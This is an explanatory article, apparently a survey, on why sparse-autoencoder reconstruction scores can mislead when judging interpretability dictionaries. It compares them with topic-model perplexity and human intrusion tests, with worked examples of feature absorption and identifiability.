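# Why Reconstruction Scores Can Mislead When Judging Interpretability Dictionaries

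## How dictionaries and topic models work and how they are scored

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. One of their main tools is the dictionary, a large set of directions learned from the network's internal numbers. They hope that these directions will match concepts a person can name, such as "is French text". They usually learn a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that picks out a few directions for each internal state and rebuilds the state as a sum of them. Researchers mostly rank SAEs by how closely the rebuilt state matches the original when the SAE can use only a few directions. This ranking is easy to compute and needs no human judge, but it does not test whether the directions correspond to anything a person would recognize.

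Topic modeling, which looks for recurring themes in large collections of documents, had a similar problem earlier. Researchers ranked topic models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, until a 2009 study with human judges found that better perplexity did not make topics more readable. The two cases are similar enough to compare, but they differ in one way that affects the conclusion. Both the similarity and the difference depend on how each kind of model works.

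### Superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In language models, it seems rare for one of these numbers, or neurons, to stand for a single concept, and many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in very small networks that had to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two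 pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since reading one concept also picks up a little of its neighbors, but rare concepts seldom occur together, so interference stays low. High-dimensional spaces can also hold many concepts with little overlap, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

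If superposition holds, older tools for decomposing a vector can't list all the concepts it may represent. Principal component analysis, for instance, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Dictionaries are therefore built with more entries than the vector has dimensions, but these entries are only candidates and may not be the network's own concepts.

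### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

SAEs descend from decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Take an activation x with n numbers and a dictionary with M directions, where M is much larger than n. For the language model GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents. A latent is one unit of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength on each input. The encoder computes all the strengths at once:

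f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row of weights per latent, so the multiplication gives each latent a raw score for how strongly its pattern appears in x. The two vectors b are learned offsets. ReLU sets every negative score to zero. The result, f(x), is the sparse code, a list of M strengths of which nearly all are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

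Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, plus an offset. Training adjusts the weights over a large sample of activations to make this loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the strengths, and a larger λ allows more error in exchange for a smaller sum. The sum replaces the ideal penalty, the number of active latents, because a count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Training usually also fixes the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise it could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions.

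The stand-in has a cost, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate with a single latent. Let its correct strength be 1 and let λ be 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½. The SAE could have rebuilt the activation perfectly and instead returns half of it. This systematic underestimate goes by the name of shrinkage, and it prompted several of the later designs. In a line each, the main versions work as follows:

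- ReLU SAEs, the baseline above, leave on every latent with a positive score and rely on the penalty for sparsity.
- TopK SAEs keep the k highest scores on each input, set the rest to zero and do without the penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same rule to a whole batch. With k = 32 and 4,096 activations in the batch, the 131,072 highest scores survive, and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
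- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, discard scores below it and pass higher ones unchanged; their training penalizes the count of active latents itself, with an estimated gradient.
- Gated SAEs use one path to decide whether a latent is on and another to set its strength, and penalize only the first.
- Matryoshka SAEs must rebuild the activation from the first part of the dictionary alone, then from a larger part, and so on, which keeps general concepts in the early latents.
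- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each for its fit to whatever the earlier choices have left unexplained.

Most of these designs came with evidence about how well they reconstruct activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) showed that TopK reconstructs activations better than ReLU at equal sparsity, and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) showed that JumpReLU does at least as well as TopK. For BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues measured reconstruction and its effect on the language model's predictions, but did not test whether people could make sense of the latents. They expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two architectures are so similar, and they may well be right.

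The last two versions on the list were designed for other purposes. The Matryoshka design accepts slightly worse reconstruction to stop specific latents from taking over cases that belong to general ones. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built the Matching Pursuit SAE for concepts arranged in a hierarchy. They argue that a single-pass encoder captures such concepts badly.

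### Reconstruction scores

Mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many inputs. Its value depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always returns the average activation. One minus this ratio is the explained variance, which is 0 for the trivial reconstruction and 1 for a perfect one. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. More active latents make reconstruction easier, so neither the error nor L0 is enough to judge a dictionary alone. Researchers therefore train SAEs at several sparsity levels and plot the best reconstruction score reached at each L0. They usually compare dictionaries by this curve, called the sparsity-fidelity frontier.

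Mean squared error and explained variance concern the activation alone. A further score, loss recovered, concerns what the network does with it. The experimenter runs the language model on ordinary text, swaps the activation at one layer for its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run as usual and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average surprise at the next token, in units called nats. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose *SAEBench* is a benchmark for SAEs, the score is

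(H* − H0) / (Horig − H0)

where Horig is the loss of the untouched model, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H0 the loss when the experimenter sets the activation to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model has a loss of 3.0, the model with the activation zeroed has 12.0, and the model with the reconstruction has 3.3. The score is (3.3 − 12.0) / (3.0 − 12.0) = 0.967, which looks close to perfect. Yet the loss has risen by 0.3 nats per token, so the model now gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only about 74% of the probability it gave before. The score is high because zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does better.

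The score depends heavily on the baseline. If the experimenter had put in the average activation instead of zeros, and the loss had then been 5.0, the same SAE would have scored 0.85. Researchers use both baselines, and Shi and colleagues caution that scores with different denominators need separate interpretation.

Gao and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024 with their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and worked on activations from GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model. Its loss recovered was 98.2% against the zero baseline. They considered this figure uninformative and translated the loss into the pretraining compute a language model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 does when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Such a model would need only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

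Error in the activation and damage to the output often move together. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, the relation followed a clean power law, though it broke when they changed k after training. The two can also diverge, because squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use that variation. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024), who compared an ordinary SAE with one trained on its effects in later layers. The ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while the other used two. Disturbing that direction anywhere after the first token barely changed the model's output.

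### Latent Dirichlet allocation and perplexity

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. The classic version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003. As a simplification, LDA treats each document as the output of a random process. The process first draws the document's topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1. It then draws the document's length. For each position in the document, it draws a topic according to θ, and then a word from that topic. Fitting the model means finding the topics and proportions that make the observed words probable.

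Take an invented vocabulary of four words, two topics, and a document that is 70% the first topic and 30% the second.

| Word | First topic | Second topic | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| oven | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.21 |
| price | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| shares | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The last column is the weighted average of the other two, so "flour" gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. LDA doesn't label the topics, but a reader would probably call them "cooking" and "markets". A topic is useful to a reader only if its most probable words suggest a label.

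To score such a model, the researcher keeps some documents out of the fitting and computes the probability that the fitted model gives to them, the held-out likelihood. The proportions of a new document are unknown, so the full calculation averages over all the proportions it might have, weighted by the Dirichlet distribution. In practice this average has to be approximated. Perplexity puts the result on a per-word scale:

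perplexity = exp(− total log-likelihood of the held-out words / number of held-out words)

Suppose a held-out document reads "flour flour price oven" and its proportions are known to be 70 and 30. Its probability is 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.29 × 0.21, about 0.0088, and its perplexity is about 3.27. This means the model's uncertainty at each word is the same as in a choice among 3.27 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and guessing evenly among the four words would give 4.

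Perplexity is also the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. In the previous section's example, the rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 increases the language model's perplexity from about 20 to about 27. Loss recovered therefore reflects the perplexity of the language model under study, whereas topic modelers measure the perplexity of the topic model.

### From topic model to autoencoder

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, derives the SAE loss from a suitable topic model. Minimizing the loss gives a maximum a posteriori estimate in that model, which is the most probable value of an unknown given the data and a prior belief.

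The continuous topic model keeps the structure of LDA but replaces words with vectors. Its data are embeddings, each a single vector that represents a whole document or image. As in LDA, each document has topic proportions θ drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The document receives a random number of contributions, each from one topic. Each contribution has a direction, drawn from a normal distribution around the topic's own direction, and a positive strength, drawn from a Gamma distribution. The embedding D is the sum of these contributions plus Gaussian noise.

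The derivation then needs some assumptions. The contributions must be very many and very small, with a finite total. Every contribution must point exactly along its topic's direction. The total strengths of different topics must be independent of one another, given θ. Write W for the matrix of topic directions and a for the list of total strengths per topic. The embedding then becomes D = Wa plus noise, which is the SAE's decoder without its offset. With noise variance σ², the quantity to minimize is

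‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ (1 − α_k) log θ_k

up to a constant. Here s is the sum of all the strengths, κ and β are the shape and rate of its Gamma prior, and the α_k are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution. Set κ and every α_k to 1, and both logarithmic terms vanish. Strengths cannot be negative, so s equals ‖a‖₁. What remains is a squared error plus β‖a‖₁, which is the SAE loss after rescaling, with λ = 2σ²β.

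For TopK and BatchTopK, Girrbach and Akata replace the first assumption with a hard limit on the number of active topics, and treat the encoder's choice as a substitute for a search too large to carry out. *Priors in Time* (2025) gives a similar Bayesian interpretation of these two designs without a topic model. In that interpretation, TopK sets the strength of the sparsity constraint separately for each input, while BatchTopK uses one strength for the whole batch.

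The derivation supports a somewhat weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. One step assumes that κ is large, so that a document's strengths match its proportions θ, but the last step sets κ to 1. The match with the SAE loss is exact for the simplified model in between, which differs noticeably from LDA. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that the independence assumption excludes Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs. They also use embeddings of whole documents, whereas interpretability researchers mostly apply SAEs to the activation at a single token. The model's latents have no word distributions, so Girrbach and Akata learn these distributions in a separate step after training. They conclude that latents are thematic components and not directions for steering a model. The derivation makes this interpretation natural but cannot prove it, because a shared objective does not show how a network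 produced its activations or how it uses them.

The result is still useful for comparing scores, because the squared error in the SAE loss is, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood of the activation given its code. A reconstruction score on unseen activations is therefore closely related to held-out likelihood, and it is reasonable to ask whether it fails in the same way. The two are not equivalent, because held-out likelihood averages over all the proportions a document might have, whereas a reconstruction score uses only the code that the encoder returns and does not penalize a complicated one. Papers therefore need to report L0 alongside a reconstruction score, but they can report perplexity alone.

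### Faithfulness and interpretability

A topic model summarizes a collection of documents for readers. If its topics are clear and cover the material, a historian or sociologist has little reason to care that another model would have predicted the next word slightly better. An SAE must also describe what a particular network represents and computes. A good dictionary therefore needs both faithfulness, the degree to which it preserves what the network represents and does, and interpretability, the degree to which people can understand its latents.

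Faithfulness and readability can exist without each other. The raw activation describes itself perfectly but is nearly unreadable. A set of latents that each fire on a single word would be easy to read but would miss most of what a language model does. *Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, describes the two aims as being in tension because useful decompositions have to be faithful, readable ones have to be sparse, and more sparsity usually means less faithfulness for a given method and dictionary size. The paper treats sparsity as a measurable proxy for interpretability.

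Topic modelers could drop perplexity and lose little that their readers cared about, but SAE researchers cannot drop reconstruction. The latents leave out whatever part of the network's state the SAE fails to rebuild, and that part can matter. Shi and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues, who used SAE latents to trace how a small language model, Pythia-70M, handles subject-verb agreement. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behavior, but only when the reconstruction error was kept as an extra component. Removing the error in the main stream of activations severely disrupted the model. A dictionary with poor reconstruction can thus give a readable account of a network while leaving out parts the network needs to work. Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

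Good reconstruction does not guarantee faithfulness either. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve the model's outputs. The SAEs preserved them well, but their latents varied with the random seed, and the later layers computed the outputs differently than in the original model. A dictionary can therefore have high loss recovered even if its latents misdescribe how the network reached its answer.

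## Mathematical reasons why better reconstruction can mean worse concepts

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still explain nothing. For example, an SAE could have one latent for each activation in a fixed set, with that activation scaled to length 1 as both the latent's direction and its encoder weights. If only the highest-scoring latent fires, each activation is reconstructed by its own latent, because no other vector of length 1 has as large a dot product with it. The reconstruction is exact at L0 = 1, but each latent fires on a single data point and only identifies that point.

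This dictionary does badly on new activations, since it can only return the nearest direction it has stored. Researchers would notice this because they test SAEs on unseen data. The example still matters as an extreme case of how a wider dictionary can reach the same error with fewer active latents, by storing more specific patterns. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same error on test images. The narrow ones, with a high L0, learned small fragments of digits. SAEs of intermediate width learned pen strokes that several digits share, and the widest and sparsest learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. Ranking these SAEs by L0 would put the widest first, although the strokes explain more about how digits are built up.

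### Feature absorption

Suppose a network represents "mammal" with a direction a of length 1, and "pig" by adding a perpendicular direction b, also of length 1. The activation is then a + b on a pig and a on any other mammal. A faithful dictionary has one latent for a and one for b. Another dictionary keeps the latent for a but replaces the one for b with a latent along a + b, which can reconstruct the pig activation by itself.

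| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | a and b | a and (a + b)/√2 |
| Strengths on a pig | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Strengths on another mammal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| L1 cost of a pig | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the second code. The "mammal" latent, with weights a − b, scores 1 on other mammals and 1 − 1 = 0 on pigs. The "pig" latent, with weights √2 b, scores 0 on other mammals and 1.41 on pigs.

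If pigs are 5% of mammal tokens, the average L1 penalty per mammal token falls from 1.05 to about 1.02, and L0 falls from 1.05 to 1. Reconstruction error stays at zero, so the absorbing dictionary has a lower training loss and a better tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity. But its "mammal" latent fails to fire on 5% of mammal tokens. A researcher who looked only at the tokens where it fires would see nothing wrong, because they are all mammal tokens.

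*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure feature absorption and proved that it can develop gradually. In the proof, the "pig" direction is b + δa, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption. The reconstruction is perfect at every δ, while the L1 penalty for a pig falls from 2 to 1. The penalty ends at 1 because directions in the proof can have any length. If every direction must have length 1, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41. Gradient descent can therefore move from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one without the loss ever rising.

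Training can still favor absorption without an L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places whenever a pig appears, and the SAE can improve its reconstruction score by using that place for something else.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using each token's first letter, a concept whose correct answer is always known. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction from labeled activations, and then found the latent closest to that direction. Latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short", but latent 1085 did. Latent 1085 responds to variants of "short", and its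 direction contains a small "starts with S" component. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been relying on that component.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted a case only if the main latents for a letter did not fire at all and one other latent had by far the largest effect. In their toy models, a general latent sometimes kept firing weakly on cases that another latent had mostly absorbed, and their measure would miss this.

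Absorption is a harmful form of feature splitting, in which a latent from a small dictionary divides into several narrower latents in a larger one. Splitting can be harmless, as when one Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", which a reader can easily identify and combine. Absorption leaves exceptions that nobody would guess from a latent's description. Rewarding a low L0 favors splitting even when it adds nothing new. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two concepts that sometimes occur together. If the dictionary gets a third latent for the combination, and the other two then fire only when their concept occurs alone, the reconstruction stays the same and L0 always falls.

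### Different dictionaries with the same score

Different dictionaries can also have exactly the same training loss. Replacing a latent of strength 1 with two copies that have the same direction and a strength of 0.5 each changes neither the reconstruction nor the L1 penalty. The same is true for strengths of 0.3 and 0.7. L0 rises from 1 to 2, but a ReLU SAE is trained with the L1 penalty, which doesn't depend on the number of active latents. TopK training discourages copies more, because each active copy uses one of the K latents allowed to be active.

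Even L0 does not penalize the copies if they never fire on the same input. One might fire on mammals in French text and the other on mammals in all other text. If the activation also encodes the language, a ReLU encoder can separate the two cases. The reconstruction error, L1 penalty and L0 are then all the same as with a single "mammal" latent.

Without pressure toward sparsity, good reconstruction is almost no evidence that a dictionary has found the right concepts. For activations with n numbers, any n perpendicular directions and their opposites give 2n latents that can rebuild every activation exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that sparsity removes much of this freedom to choose directions, because most rotations of a sparse code make more latents active. Even with sparsity, if two concepts always occur together, no training objective based on reconstruction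 can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a related result for SAEs and similar methods. When concepts are so rare that at most one is active at a time, an SAE has zero error if it maps each concept's direction back to itself. With more latents than concepts, many different dictionaries do this. In one of their examples, an SAE with almost no error had learned none of the four true directions. Their loss has no sparsity penalty, so the result shows that good reconstruction alone is not enough to recover the true directions, but it doesn't rule out that a penalty would help.

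Training can also get stuck. In another example from Tang and colleagues, an SAE has two latents for two perpendicular concepts. One latent fires on both concepts and returns an even mixture of them, while the other never fires. A perfect dictionary exists, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't improve the SAE as long as the same latents fire. Tang and colleagues also prove that hierarchies of concepts make absorption possible at points where training gets stuck. Chanin and colleagues explain absorption differently, by proving that it lowers the loss.

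As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose tying some latents to known directions, such as the average activation for a labeled category. This leaves fewer possible solutions, but researchers must know some of the concepts in advance.

Non-uniqueness also appears in practice. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which the latents of TopK SAEs depended heavily on the random seed. At most one of two conflicting dictionaries can be the true one, and similar reconstruction scores do not show which.

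### Correlated concepts and the wrong L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of concepts that are actually active, although researchers usually treat it as a free choice. If L0 is below that value, an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing concepts that tend to occur together.

Their smallest example has two perpendicular concepts, each with strength 1. The first is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The SAE can use only one latent per input. If its latents match the two concepts, it loses one concept whenever both are active, so the expected squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Tilting the first latent toward the second concept, in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, raises the error from 0 to 0.308 when the first concept is active alone, but lowers it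 from 1 to 0.077 when both are active. The expected error falls to 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077, or about 0.154.

The example has an even better solution, which the proof excludes by keeping the second latent fixed. The second concept never occurs without the first, just as every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with one latent for the first concept and one for the sum of both has no error. This is the absorbing dictionary again, so an L0 that is too low can lead to absorption even without an L1 penalty.

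Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for any number of concepts, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when too few latents are allowed to fire. Suppose a latent fires on an input where another concept is active but left out because of this limit. Tilting the latent toward the missing concept by a small amount ε recovers part of that concept, which reduces the error in proportion to ε. The tilt increases the error on other inputs in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error.

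The proof assumes an SAE without offsets and predicts that a latent will tilt toward the missing concept whenever two concepts occur together in this way. In the experiments, latents instead took on a positive component of positively correlated concepts, a negative component of negatively correlated ones, and no component of uncorrelated ones. This is probably because an SAE with offsets can supply the average amount of a missing concept, so only departures from that average matter. Negative mixing could be common in language, where most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter".

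Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured the effect on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. A sparsity-fidelity plot would therefore rank the correct dictionary below a wrong one. When L0 was 11, the trained SAE learned the true concepts. At 18, some latents mixed concepts but many remained correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE that began training at an L0 of 2 still had many wrong latents after L0 had risen to 11.

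Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between the dictionary's directions, which rises when many latents contain the same unwanted component. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, their estimate is about 200 to 250, while most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. This estimate is much less certain than the results on artificial data. In some layers the similarity hardly changes over a wide range of L0, and they suspect that one L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. The best L0 may well depend on the concept, since the first-letter latents of Chanin and colleagues were cleanest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100 in the same model, although they warned against reading an optimum into this.

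### Minimum description length

One proposed repair is minimum description length (MDL). The researcher treats a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else and, among dictionaries with the same error, chooses the one that needs the fewest bits. This adds the penalty for complicated codes that reconstruction scores lack. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the cost per token at roughly

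L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of latents and B the number of bits for one strength. Identifying which latent fired takes log₂ D bits, so a wider dictionary has a price that L0 alone does not include.

For a public SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this gives about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. For the memorizing dictionary, Ayonrinde and colleagues assume one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and report 13,993 bits. They seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them, as their own formula does, which would give about 2,006 bits. The SAE's code is still the shortest of the three. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because it captures only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact.

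The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. This is reasonable for an ordinary SAE, whose size stays the same however much data it encodes, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data. Suppose the memorizing dictionary has a latent for each of a billion observed activations. Identifying the right latent takes only about 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE needs. But each activation also adds a direction to the dictionary, which takes another 5,376 bits to send. In this case, MDL rules out memorization only if the researcher counts the bits for the dictionary as well as those for the latents.

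MDL can also discourage needless splitting. For two independent concepts that are each active on 10% of inputs, two latents need an average of 0.938 bits per input, counting only the bits that record whether each latent is on. Adding a third latent for the combination lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the average to 0.954 bits. If the concepts occur together on 8% of inputs instead of 1%, the third latent reduces the average to 0.685 bits, so it is worth adding.

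MDL is less effective against absorption. If mammals make up 10% of tokens and pigs 5% of mammals, a code that treats each latent separately needs 0.514 bits per token for the faithful dictionary and 0.498 for the absorbing one, so minimizing description length also selects the wrong dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code, which sends the specific latent only when the general one is on. The faithful dictionary then needs 0.4976 bits, against 0.4984 for the absorbing one. The order is now correct, but the difference is so small that the extra bits needed to send a second strength for each pig could reverse it.

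MDL also has practical limits. Ayonrinde and colleagues use it to choose among finished SAEs, which requires training many of them to the same error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that it therefore can't be used to choose L0 at a fixed width, because the error changes with L0. There is also little evidence that shorter descriptions are more readable. It comes mainly from the digit experiment, where the SAE with pen strokes had the shortest description.

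### When sparse recovery works

Under some conditions, a sparse code does identify the true concepts. The classical theorems use coherence, written μ, the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. It is 0 if all directions are perpendicular and 1 if two coincide. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that if an activation is a sum of fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 known directions, no other combination of equally few directions gives the same sum.

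This condition is hard to meet when a dictionary has many more directions than dimensions. By the Welch bound, any set of 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.0355. The theorem therefore guarantees a unique answer for at most 14 active directions, while the GPT-2 SAE above uses 65. Recovery may still work with 65, because the guarantee covers even the worst combination of directions and typical ones may be easier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a later result by Wu and Yu that allows far more active directions, on the order of 1/μ². But it guarantees only local identifiability, so training could still end at a different dictionary.

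Donoho and Elad's theorem assumes the directions are known, but an SAE also has to learn them. Spielman and colleagues proved in 2012 that an efficient algorithm can recover the directions as well, but only for a dictionary with as many directions as dimensions, so their result does not cover superposition.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study SAEs that use the same weights for the encoder and decoder. They prove that the correct dictionary is the only optimum if it has one latent per concept, no two concept directions overlap positively, and concepts are so rare that in practice two almost never occur together.

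In one of their examples, three concepts share two dimensions, with the second and third in opposite directions. Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third partly cancel, so an SAE with the correct dictionary returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the third concept has disappeared and the second looks weaker than the first. A better dictionary would not help, because the activation no longer contains the missing information.

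More encouragingly, Chen and colleagues prove that their training method, which adjusts each latent's offset to control how often it fires, recovers every concept under certain conditions on the data. They assume that each activation is a sum of a limited number of concepts with positive strengths, and they allow more concepts than dimensions. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, a practical version of the method reconstructed activations about as well as the best existing methods and learned more consistent latents across runs than TopK. This consistency is a good sign, although a method can make the same mistake in every run.

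Language models probably do not meet such conditions very well. On the token "Canada", a model may represent "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" all at once. Several of these concepts are common, and some imply others, which is the situation that leads to absorption. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention work by Engels and colleagues that found concepts arranged in a circle. According to Zhao, it is an open question under what conditions an SAE's dictionary is identifiable.

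Poor reconstruction still counts against a dictionary when L0 is high. If activations are sparse sums of concept directions, a correct dictionary with a good encoder can reconstruct them closely when enough latents are allowed to fire. A large error at a high L0 therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing directions, that the encoder sets the wrong strengths, or that the activations are not sparse sums. The same inference fails at a low L0, because even a correct dictionary has to leave out some active concepts.

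## Experiments in which people judged topics and latents

Worked examples can prove that a dictionary with a good reconstruction score can have the wrong concepts, but not how often this happens in practice or whether a reader would notice. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) studied the equivalent question about topic models using people recruited online. Until then, researchers had mostly printed a few sensible-looking topics as evidence that the rest were meaningful.

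### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

In a word intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Five of them are the most probable words of a single topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so that people don't reject it just for being rare. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", nothing connects the words and people have to guess. The score of a topic, its model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

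model precision = number of people who chose the true intruder / number of people asked

Random guessing would give a model precision of one in six on average. One topic from New York Times articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis", one of the topic's own words, so its model precision was at most 0.125.

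Topic intrusion tests whether a model assigns sensible topics to documents. A person reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest proportions in that document according to the model, and the intruder is a random choice from the topics with low proportions. The score of a document is its topic log odds:

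topic log odds = average over people of (log θ of the true intruder − log θ of the topic the person chose)

Here θ is the proportion the model assigned to a topic in that document. A person who finds the intruder contributes zero, which is normally the best possible value. A wrong choice lowers the score more if the model assigned the chosen topic a large proportion. Suppose the intruder has a proportion of 0.01, and six of eight people find it while the other two choose a topic with a proportion of 0.10. The score is 2 × (log 0.01 − log 0.10) / 8, or about −0.58. If the chosen topic had a proportion of 0.40, the same answers would score −0.92. Topic log odds therefore depend on both how the model distributes its proportions and how often people find the intruder.

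Documents about one specific thing, such as the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high on this test. The article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, had one of the lowest scores.

### Perplexity against human judgment

Chang and colleagues used 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. They removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. They fitted LDA and two other kinds of model to each collection, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, for 18 fitted models in total. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) is an older method that fits each document's topic proportions separately and has no prior for them. The correlated topic model (CTM) has a prior that allows some topics to occur together more often than others. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, earned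 $0.07 to $0.15 for each job of ten tests, and eight workers did each job.

To measure prediction, the researchers kept 20% of the documents out of the fitting and computed the average log-likelihood per word. They estimated one set of topic proportions for each held-out document instead of averaging over all possible ones, which brings their measure closer to a reconstruction score. They reported log-likelihoods, which convert easily to perplexity. LDA with 50 topics had −7.3214 per word on the New York Times articles, and exp(7.3214) is about 1,512. The full set of perplexities, where lower is better, looks like this:

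| Collection and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 50 | 1,512 | 1,531 | 1,538 |
| New York Times, 100 | 1,445 | 1,429 | 1,456 |
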